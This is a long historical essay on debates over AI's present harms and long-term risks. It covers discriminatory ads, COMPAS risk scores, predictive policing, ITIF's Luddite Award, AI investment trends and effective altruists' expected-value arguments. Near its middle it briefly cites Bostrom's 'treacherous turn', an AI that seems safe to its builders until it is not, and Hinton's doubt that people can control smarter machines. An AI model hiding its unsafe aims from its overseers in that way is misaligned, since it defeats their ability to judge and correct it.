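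A search for the name of Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, brought up an advertisement that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, had paid for the advertisement but had no arrest record for her. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), she collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She then searched for them on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. On the site with more of these advertisements, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely than a white-identifying name to bring up one that suggested an arrest.

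The gap was wider for some names. On one of the two sites, searches for names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up such advertisements 81 to 86% of the time, against 23 to 29% for names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. An employer looking up two equally qualified applicants could easily get the wrong idea about one of them. Nobody could say who was at fault, because advertisers supplied Google with several possible texts and a bid, and Google's software chose among them. Instant Checkmate said it gave Google the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name.

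In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) ran a randomised experiment, which allowed them to establish a cause. They wrote a program that simulated people browsing the web and set their gender on Google's settings page, making some men and others women. Both groups then visited websites about employment. Google afterwards showed the simulated men more advertisements from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries. The gender setting must have caused the difference, but Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible, and they did not claim the problem was widespread.

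The best-known case involved people in jail. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their records over the next two years. It counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk", and a new arrest as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

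| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew attention to the first two rows. A black defendant who would stay out of trouble was almost twice as likely as a white one to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe relied on results like the third row, according to ProPublica's reply to the company. It considered the test unbiased because a higher-risk score meant about the same for both groups.

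Both calculations are correct. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the test misses. The share of harmless people whom the test wrongly flags is then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a test flagged as higher-risk went on to reoffend, and the test missed 35% of those who reoffended. It would still flag 46% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 28% of the white defendants who did not. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if reoffending rates differ between two groups, a test whose higher-risk scores are equally reliable for both must either flag a larger share of non-reoffenders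 in one group or miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group.

ProPublica had also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2%, not ProPublica's 45.1%, but the correction hardly changes the first two rows of the table, so the harm to the people wrongly flagged was real. A better program could make fewer mistakes, but as long as the reoffending rates differed, someone would have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and Northpointe had in effect made that choice for the judges.

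Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend on where the police look. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the algorithm of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that police who followed it would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of whites, although drug use was roughly equal. The error could also grow over time, because police find more crime where they patrol more, and the new arrests go into the records the program uses to send them back.

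This was a simulation, as The Markup (2021) pointed out, and Oakland's police had not acted on these predictions. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. That is evidence against the charge that the software is worse than people, but it does not show that either was fair.

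### The research that Crawford and Calo found missing

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, who worked on robotics policy at the University of Washington, turned such cases into a general argument. Crawford had written about discrimination by AI in the New York Times in the summer of 2016. That October, she and Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) in Nature, the same week the White House released a report on the future of AI. They had helped organise the four workshops behind that report.

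The blind spot was the lack of an agreed way to study AI's lasting effects on people, even though hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using it. Crawford and Calo accepted that AI might do no worse than people and might even help reduce human prejudice. But they cited Sweeney and ProPublica as evidence that the known failures often harmed groups that were already disadvantaged.

Crawford and Calo thought the existing ways of dealing with AI's present problems were useful but insufficient. Companies fixed faults after a public outcry, as Google did in 2015 when its image software labelled a black couple as gorillas. Designers consulted future users about their values, but usually assumed that someone would build the system anyway. Philosophers and commentators used thought experiments, and Crawford and Calo grouped superintelligence with the trolley problem, in which a person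 must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. Writers on self-driving cars often used the trolley problem, but it gives little help with deciding how safe a car should be before it goes on the road, or whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which considers how a system affects everyone it touches, at every stage from the first idea to regulation. They gave the example of Chicago, where an algorithm identified the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study from that September had found that these people became more likely to attract police attention, with no reduction in crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of policing behind the data, ask residents about it, and find out whether the police used similar methods to identify officers likely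 to commit misconduct.

In another example, a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications recommended sending those with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care, and the program classified them as low risk. A programmer who looked only at the data could easily miss this error, which someone who knew the hospital's rules would be more likely to catch. Crawford and Calo did not report that the recommendation had harmed anyone.

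Crawford and Calo made a strong case for a neglected kind of research, and that case became part of the programme of AI ethics, the field concerned mainly with present harms and with who holds power over AI. Their case for the distraction claim was weaker. According to the article's introductory line, fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. In the text, Crawford and Calo wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate" and that superintelligence was the most discussed of them. They gave no count of articles, grants or researchers, and their only reference for this was Bostrom's book.

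Crawford and Calo's own account also suggests a different cause. They complained that "even the many researchers who reject the prospect" of a singularity supported putting barely tested systems into courts and hospitals. Fear of superintelligence cannot have distracted people who did not believe in it. The researchers' enthusiasm for the technology seems a better explanation, along with companies' freedom to test their systems on the public, which Crawford and Calo also criticised. They asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on social research, but did not ask anyone to take the money from AI safety.

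Calo later criticized Musk more sharply. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, he found it "interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing everyone when someone had died in a self-driving car that Musk had built. This is a fair comment on Musk's priorities, but to support the distraction claim, Calo would have needed to show that the warnings drew regulators' or the public's attention away from the crash.

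### Who was losing attention

The complaint was older than Bostrom's book. The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 met at Asilomar in California, where, according to Khatchadourian, its members worried about "a perception of urgency" that could cause unfounded alarm. They blamed this largely on transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The researchers decided that their field's attention was better spent on near-term concerns, so talk of superintelligence had not distracted them. McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term questions, was less comfortable and did not want to say that he was 99% certain of being safe for fifty years.

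By 2015 Bostrom was worried about the opposite kind of distraction. More researchers were taking the ethics of AI seriously, but most of them were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that this work "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term", and added that it might be useful to build bridges to these researchers. Bostrom and his critics both believed that attention was limited and that the other side was getting too much of it. They may both have been right, because the critics were talking mainly about newspapers and Bostrom was talking about researchers.

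In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio worried that claims of extreme danger would confuse the public and might harm AI research by driving away investors and students, or even lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. These are also harms from the publicity, but an AI laboratory losing investors is very different from a defendant receiving the wrong risk score.

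Geoffrey Hinton worried about both the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. After a meeting at the Royal Society in London in 2015, he told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070, but that political systems would use it "to terrorize people", and that agencies such as the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. He also doubted that people could control a machine smarter than themselves, since less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

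## The think tank that said the warnings threatened AI's benefits

Bengio feared that talk of extreme danger would drive investors away. This became the main argument of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank behind the Luddite Award. Its founder and president, Robert Atkinson, expected AI to relieve poverty and cure diseases. He thought that talk of human extinction distracted people from these benefits and might also cost the field money if it frightened voters and legislators.

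### The debate of June 2015

ITIF held a public debate on the question in Washington on 30 June 2015. Its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, mentioned a view that such fears were "hyperbolic nonsense" and harmful to technological progress. Atkinson sat on the panel with Russell, two robotics researchers and Nate Soares, who now ran MIRI.

Atkinson said "We should be tripling AI research" but apocalyptic talk was taking the country in the opposite direction, according to InsideSources. He scolded the other panellists for earlier statements that suggested to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) quoted him as expecting "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality". He thought machines with purposes of their own were a very long way off, but Russell's argument about badly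 written goals doesn't depend on such machines.

Soares denied that he wanted anyone to stop. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quoted his complaint that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, while very little time went into making them follow human goals. He told Atkinson that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out humanity "would be a huge frickin' deal". But he agreed that the coverage was sensational, and said he could hardly appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

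Russell used his image of the cliff and added that people disagree about values, which makes it harder to give a machine the right goals. He also compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, whose damage becomes irreversible past a certain point.

Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more doubtful about the technology. She said that even if robots played soccer very well by 2050, they would "only know how to play soccer". She compared AI to text messaging. People who text while driving cause accidents, but nobody proposes removing texting from phones, and governments make rules for drivers instead. The comparison suits a tool that people misuse, but it is less helpful for a machine that faithfully carries out a badly written goal, because using the machine more carefully would not fix the goal.

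Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech did not want to leave the matter to his fellow AI researchers and roboticists. "We are an arrogant crew," he said. He told FedScoop afterwards that researchers applying for National Science Foundation grants should have to explain the social implications of their work, though no ethics panel would review their explanations. His proposal was closer to what Crawford and Calo would soon ask for than to anything Atkinson or Soares proposed.

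The panellists' estimates of when superintelligence might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. According to ITIF's own summary, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, they still generally agreed on research to make sure that machines work as designed. Veloso wanted more money for building protections into AI, and she and Russell both had grants from the Future of Life Institute, as Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*. Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening. He and Russell therefore wanted much the same research but disagreed about how scientists should talk about it in public.

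### The Luddite Award

That December ITIF turned the argument into a joke at the scientists' expense. Its annual Luddite Award, named after the Ned Ludd whose followers smashed looms in the early nineteenth century, goes to whoever has done most to hold back innovation. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December. Two of them concerned AI:

- "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking as the named examples
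- advocates of a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky
- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence-plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driver's licences
- Wyoming, for in effect outlawing citizen science
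- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red-light cameras

In the accompanying report, ITIF gave two reasons for nominating the alarmists. The first was that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, which ITIF said "should not be debatable" (Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*). The second was that the campaign against AI could dry up research funds, except for money spent on controlling it. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quoted Atkinson asking which legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

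ITIF objected to a ban on autonomous weapons because they could replace soldiers in battle. It thought they might also kill fewer civilians, if engineers could program them to attack only known combatants.

After a month of public online voting, ITIF announced in January 2016 that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. That was a clear lead among ten candidates, but visitors to a think tank's website are not a representative sample of the public. In the same announcement, Atkinson said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone did as much as Musk to advance AI research. But he thought remarks like the one about summoning the demon took AI "two steps back". A year earlier, ITIF had sided with Musk by giving the award to four states that had stopped Tesla from opening stores to sell its cars directly to customers.

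### Replies to the award

Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that if Turing, Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They said the aim was to let AI research continue by keeping it beneficial. They wrote that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that their fields had flourished afterwards. ITIF had said nobody should debate its timescale of a century, but they replied that surveys of AI researchers had produced answers from "never" to fairly soon.

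They also used Atkinson's argument about money against him. If nobody worked on safety, they wrote, a failure like the stock market's flash crash might destroy public confidence and slow AI research far more directly than warnings would. Atkinson had no good answer to this in his report, since he too thought public confidence determined how much money AI received. He and his critics disagreed about whether warnings or accidents threatened that confidence more.

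Gizmodo Australia found most of the nominations reasonable but thought ITIF had "gone too far" with the two on AI. It argued that Atkinson's worry about funding was overstated because companies were already spending billions on AI. Its writer doubted that robotic weapons could tell combatants from civilians, and wanted people to be able to warn of dangers without being called Luddites. In *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, Patel called the label ridiculous but agreed with ITIF that predictions of an AI apocalypse fed public fears.

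In February 2016 a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, carried a harsher reply. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used to mock wasteful public spending from 1975 to 1988. He often targeted government-supported research, and people later blamed him for making scientists afraid to take risks. ITIF, which exists to promote innovation, had copied his method. The writer called the “Luddite” label a dishonest way to cut off debate, and asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty were Luddites too.

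The same writer suggested that ITIF wanted to please the handful of technology companies that provided most of its funding. ITIF did get about two-thirds of its money from technology companies, according to NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder*, a reprinted Washington Post feature from late 2015. ITIF's *Our Supporters* now lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists Anthropic and Musk's company SpaceX. This funding is a reason to check ITIF's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that ITIF was wrong about what frightens investors.

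### Less alarm, or alarm about something else

Ng and Atkinson both thought that the warnings about superintelligence were a distraction, but they disagreed about jobs. Ng wanted policymakers to worry about truck drivers losing work to automation. The year before, ITIF's list of nominees had included "media and pundits" who said that robots were killing jobs.

Atkinson set out the difference himself in June 2016. In *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) named five myths about AI: that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. Four of the five are about present harms or effects that critics expected soon. He answered that:

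- savings from automation would return to the economy as lower prices or higher wages and create jobs elsewhere;
- machines would help people make smarter decisions;
- existing privacy laws would cover data that AI systems analysed;
- in most cases the systems were less biased than human decision-makers.

ProPublica's findings on COMPAS, published the month before, do not refute the last of these answers, because ProPublica did not test whether judges made fewer or fairer mistakes without the program. But Atkinson's comparison would not satisfy Crawford and Calo, who wanted researchers to study AI's effects even where it did no worse than people. Atkinson wanted governments to help their agencies use more AI. He proposed an "innovation principle", under which governments would assume that AI was fundamentally good and deal with risks "if and when they arise".

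That is a defensible way to treat an error that someone can find and correct. A court can stop using a bad program, although that comes late for a defendant who has spent months in jail. It works badly for the irreversible harm that Russell had described at ITIF's debate. Atkinson replied that people would be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich". He also wrote that people would never build machines of human intelligence unless the machines were largely safe. This assumes that the builders could tell whether a machine was safe, which Bostrom's treacherous turn gives some reason to doubt.

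He did not reject safety research, and in the same report he called for more public money to make AI safer, more secure and more transparent, as well as more powerful.

### What happened to investment

ITIF's claim about money is easier to check than most in this debate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives worldwide corporate investment in AI, counting acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and share offerings:

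| Year | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 53.7 |
| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

Investment grew by about a third in 2015, the year of the open letters, and by another third in 2016. By 2025 it was 23 times its 2015 level. It fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, but most of the drop came in 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of November set off a new round of warnings. It then reached a record while those warnings continued.

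One narrower count does show a fall in 2015. Emerj's *AI Funding Slowed (But Didn't Stall) in 2015* reported figures from the data company CB Insights, in which funding for AI start-ups dropped from $394 million in 2014 to $310 million in 2015. Sentient Technologies alone raised $103.5 million of the 2014 total. Without that deal, the 2014 figure would be about $290 million, and funding would have grown modestly in 2015.

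Private investors may not be easily frightened by warnings, and Atkinson was at least as worried about legislators, but public funding grew too. The US government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development*, and during Donald Trump's first term the White House reported that this had risen by over 40%. Agencies requested $3.1 billion for fiscal 2024, according to Petersen's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The growth over the whole period is uncertain because the government changed how it counted spending with the 2020 budget, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, but none of these figures suggests that funding ran out.

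Atkinson could still argue that investment would have grown even faster without the alarm, and investment totals can't rule that out. But at least one alarmed person, Musk, brought money into the field. Less than two weeks before ITIF published its nominations, he and others had announced OpenAI, a non-profit company with a pledge of $1 billion, to develop AI that would benefit humanity. Russell and Tegmark called it arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. OpenAI later made ChatGPT, and in 2025 companies working on generative AI, which produces text and images, received nearly half of all private investment in AI.

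People were still making the argument in 2026, though the forecast had not held up. ITIF's *Debate* (2026) listed Atkinson, now a senior fellow, to speak in Washington on 3 October 2026 against the motion that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said on a podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", as Gizmodo reported. His argument differed slightly from Atkinson's in that he thought the gloom was discouraging investments that would make AI safer, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*.

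Huang was speaking just after a year when corporate investment in AI had more than doubled and Nvidia had become the first public company worth $4 trillion. Those figures do not show how much of the money went into safety, so they cannot settle his narrower point. But anyone who makes that point now has to explain which investments the warnings stopped. In March he put his objection more mildly, telling an audience at Nvidia's conference that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). Atkinson had told Russell and Soares much the same in 2015.

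## The criticism of effective altruism's priorities

A month after debating Atkinson in Washington, Russell and Soares joined Bostrom and Musk on a panel at Effective Altruism Global, a three-day conference that began on 31 July 2015 at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Dylan Matthews, a reporter for Vox, was in the audience. He thought of effective altruists as people who paid for malaria nets and got companies to stop caging hens.

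The movement grew partly out of GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started in 2007 to find the charities that achieve the most per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least a tenth of their future income. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan's (2015) review of MacAskill's book for the London Review of Books, retells one of his examples. A doctor who works in poor countries for 40 years might save 300 lives, but another doctor would have saved most of them anyway. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life, a financier who gives $50,000 a year to a malaria-net charity over the same period could save about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

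In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews wrote that effective altruism's central idea had already saved lives, and he praised the movement's concern for farm animals. But most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI, and several told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He feared that computer scientists had persuaded one another that computer science was the best way to save the world, and he thought the movement's "very white, very male" membership made such mistakes easier. He also suspected that research on AI risk might bring closer the disaster it was meant to prevent, and that the case for the research depended on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

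Matthews's version of the distraction claim therefore concerned farm animals as well as the world's poor, because both might lose the support of a movement unusually good at helping them.

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, to which MacAskill's organisations belonged, rejected the phrase "rounding error". They replied that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of the poor, that only a minority of the movement worked on AI, and that it was still a "big tent". Musk's panel was the one people remembered, but the programme also included a talk by Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, on why poverty should come first. Kaufman recalled in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that he had expected to be on a panel, and had to skip lunch and write the talk in two hours. He blamed himself for the mix-up.

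### The arithmetic of future lives

People called poverty a rounding error because they were counting people who had not yet been born. Boing Boing (2015) reprinted Matthews's explanation. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom estimated that there could be 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each if people travel between the stars and run emulated brains on computers.

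Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so with 10⁵² lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has an enormous expected value. Bostrom gave his estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and still concluded that reducing the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

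He had made a mistake. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰, and

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

while a hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰. A reader who asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, learned that Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. Matthews slipped too, turning "a hundred billion times as much" into "100 billion more lives". Neither slip affects the conclusion, which is itself a reason for suspicion. In a calculation about malaria nets, an error of that size would change everything.

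Matthews's own objection concerned the probability. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to MIRI. He did not believe that anyone could tell which of these two rows was closer to the truth:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, out of 10⁵² |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |

In the first row, the $1,000 gift to MIRI is better than anything else a donor could do, while in the second it saves an expected ten-trillionth of a life. At MacAskill's estimate of the cost of saving a life, $1,000 spent on bed nets saves about 0.3 lives, so MIRI is the better choice if the gift reduces the probability of extinction by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. Nobody has measured anything that would help show which side of that threshold a charity falls on, and Matthews called such probabilities "literally just made up".

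Scott Alexander answered that the smaller number was not believable. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a tornado sucks him into the air (10⁻¹²), a meteorite hits him (10⁻¹⁶) and a terrorist bomb blows him up (10⁻¹⁵). A newspaper lands on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders are the presidential candidates (10⁻⁴), that they have tied (10⁻²) and that he has won the lottery for the second week running (10⁻¹⁶ for both wins). The figures in parentheses are Alexander's estimates of the probabilities, and their product is 10⁻⁶⁵. By his reasoning, anyone who uses such a number for MIRI is saying that its research is about as unlikely to be useful as all these events are to happen together.

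Alexander wrote that "Nothing is ever 10^-66." This is an exaggeration, because any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, but that figure comes from counting equally likely orders, and nobody can do the same for a charity. Alexander's own guesses support his advice to distrust small probabilities, since he gave an election between Trump and Sanders one chance in 10,000 and Trump became the Republican nominee within a year.

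Alexander also pointed out that scientists can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike fairly well, and that it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶. Bostrom's argument applies to asteroids as well as AI, so Matthews could not rebut it by saying the probabilities for AI were invented.

Matthews's objection has another weakness. If a donor has no idea which row of the table is right and gives each an even chance, the expected number of lives saved is half of 10³⁵ plus half of almost nothing, or 5 × 10³⁴. Even a donor who is 99% sure of the second row should expect to save 10³³ lives. Donors who agree to multiply the probabilities by 10⁵² therefore can't escape the conclusion by saying they can't tell the two probabilities apart, so Matthews needed a reason to reject the multiplication itself.

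### Pascal's mugging

Matthews had such a reason, which he took from Bostrom. Many people at the conference told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI was worth more than ending poverty. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) later quoted his account of this with approval. Matthews replied that the same reasoning would require you to pay a wizard $10 if he said that humanity would die out unless you paid him to cast a spell. Even if you hardly believed him, a tiny probability multiplied by 10⁵² lives would still be a vast number.

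This is Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom (2009) wrote as a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. Pascal always maximises expected value, and he considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, however many he already has. So he hands over his wallet when the mugger promises a large enough reward.

*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which Yudkowsky introduced the puzzle, explains why it is hard to solve by giving bigger promises less belief. In the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest description gets longer. But a short description can name an immense number. In computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. The extra symbol makes the mugger's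 promise only slightly less probable but vastly increases the number of lives at stake.

Philosophers have since looked for rules that do not oblige Pascal to pay. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes one that requires a person to choose option A over option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach every level of benefit, and more likely to reach some level. A sure $10 is more likely to bring a modest benefit, while the mugger's offer is more likely to bring an astronomical one. Neither option meets this condition, so in this simple case Pascal may rationally keep his wallet.

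The effective altruists who replied to Matthews mostly agreed with him that nobody should pay the mugger. Ryan Carey, who wrote the fullest reply, complained in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) that MIRI had rejected such arguments years earlier. But Matthews was reporting what people at the conference had told him, not accusing MIRI of using those arguments, and another participant confirmed his account in the comments under Carey's reply.

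Karnofsky had noticed the same difference between MIRI and its supporters. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he knew before 2012 had argued that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity. Staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute instead expected to give positive reasons for thinking the main scenarios had a probability of "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". Both Matthews and Carey were therefore right about the people they had in mind. Bostrom does not fit neatly into either group, because he wrote both the dialogue about the mugger and the sentence about a billionth of a billionth.

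The same defence became more common as concern about AI grew. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and sets Pascal's mugging aside because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Those probabilities are indeed not tiny, but Matthews had used his tiny numbers for the chance that a gift of $1,000 would prevent the disaster.

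### Counting only people now alive

The case for research on AI risk can be made by counting only the 8 billion people now alive, without the 10⁵² lives that might come later. In this illustration, AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone alive, so the expected number of deaths is 400 million, and an extra $1 billion of research would remove some small share of that danger. The 5% is similar to the answer that machine-learning researchers later gave in a survey, but the shares are invented.

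| Share of the danger removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,000,000 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | $25,000 |

MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with nets at $3,400. GiveWell later estimated it at about $5,500, according to The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* In the middle row, then, AI research and nets are about equally good. Research is the better donation for someone who believes the top row, and nets are better for someone who believes the bottom row.

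The illustration favours research in two ways. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, and the table assumes that research never makes matters worse. But it shows that reasonable people could disagree about AI and nets because they disagree about whether research works, without mentioning the distant future.

Matthews had written that people worried about extinction valued unborn people as highly as the living. Carey replied that their argument did not require this, because the next dozen generations would together matter more than the present one even if each mattered only a tenth as much.

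Matthews had doubts about several parts of the argument that affect how likely a particular gift is to help. He wondered whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, whether AI might remain a mere tool, and what it would mean for a machine to be friendly. Carey replied that surveyed researchers gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, and that intelligence had given humans power over animals. He added that a very powerful tool could let one person rule everyone else, and that working out what "friendly" means was part of the research. He then argued that anyone unsure about these matters should put their guesses "somewhere closer to 50%", because being very uncertain is different from being very sceptical.

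Someone who knows nothing about whether people will build human-level AI might reasonably give each answer an even chance, but this reasoning does not work for whether a $1,000 gift will prevent extinction. For the gift to succeed, AI has to arrive and be dangerous, the problem has to be solvable, and researchers have to fail without that $1,000 and succeed with it. One of Carey's readers thought it plainly unreasonable to give such a gift a 25% chance of success, and a short calculation confirms this. If each gift independently had a 25% chance of preventing the catastrophe, ten donors would reduce the danger by 94%, and MIRI was already spending about $1 million every year.

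Carey made a better argument by quoting a comparison from Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. Wiblin estimated that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Nobody calls these volunteers victims of a mugging, because the result matters to so many people. Carey thought it would take a lot of argument to show that work on AI risk was much less likely to succeed than that.

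A single gift of $1,000 is a millionth of the $1 billion, so even in the middle row of the table it reduces the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 20 billion, which is 2,000 times less than the bottom of Wiblin's range. Yet it saves 0.4 lives on average, slightly more than the same money spent on nets. The chance is so small because a million donors share the effect. If all of them give, they reduce the risk by 1 in 20,000, whereas a million people who pay the wizard get nothing. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

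Wiblin's comparison is imperfect. He could estimate a volunteer's chances from past vote totals and the number of campaigners, and a volunteer knows which candidate each vote helps. Donors to AI research in 2015 had no past cases to count, and some doubted that the research would reduce the danger rather than increase it. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason to take the danger seriously and to reject 10⁻⁶⁵, but it doesn't help a donor decide which row of the table to believe.

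### Computer scientists and their conclusions

Matthews charged that computer science majors had decided that computer science would save the world. Carey replied that critics dismissed people worried about AI either way, as uninformed if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. He added that Bostrom was a philosopher, that Yudkowsky had set out to build AI but gave that up to work on making it safe, and that Russell already had a career in AI when he came to share the concern during a sabbatical.

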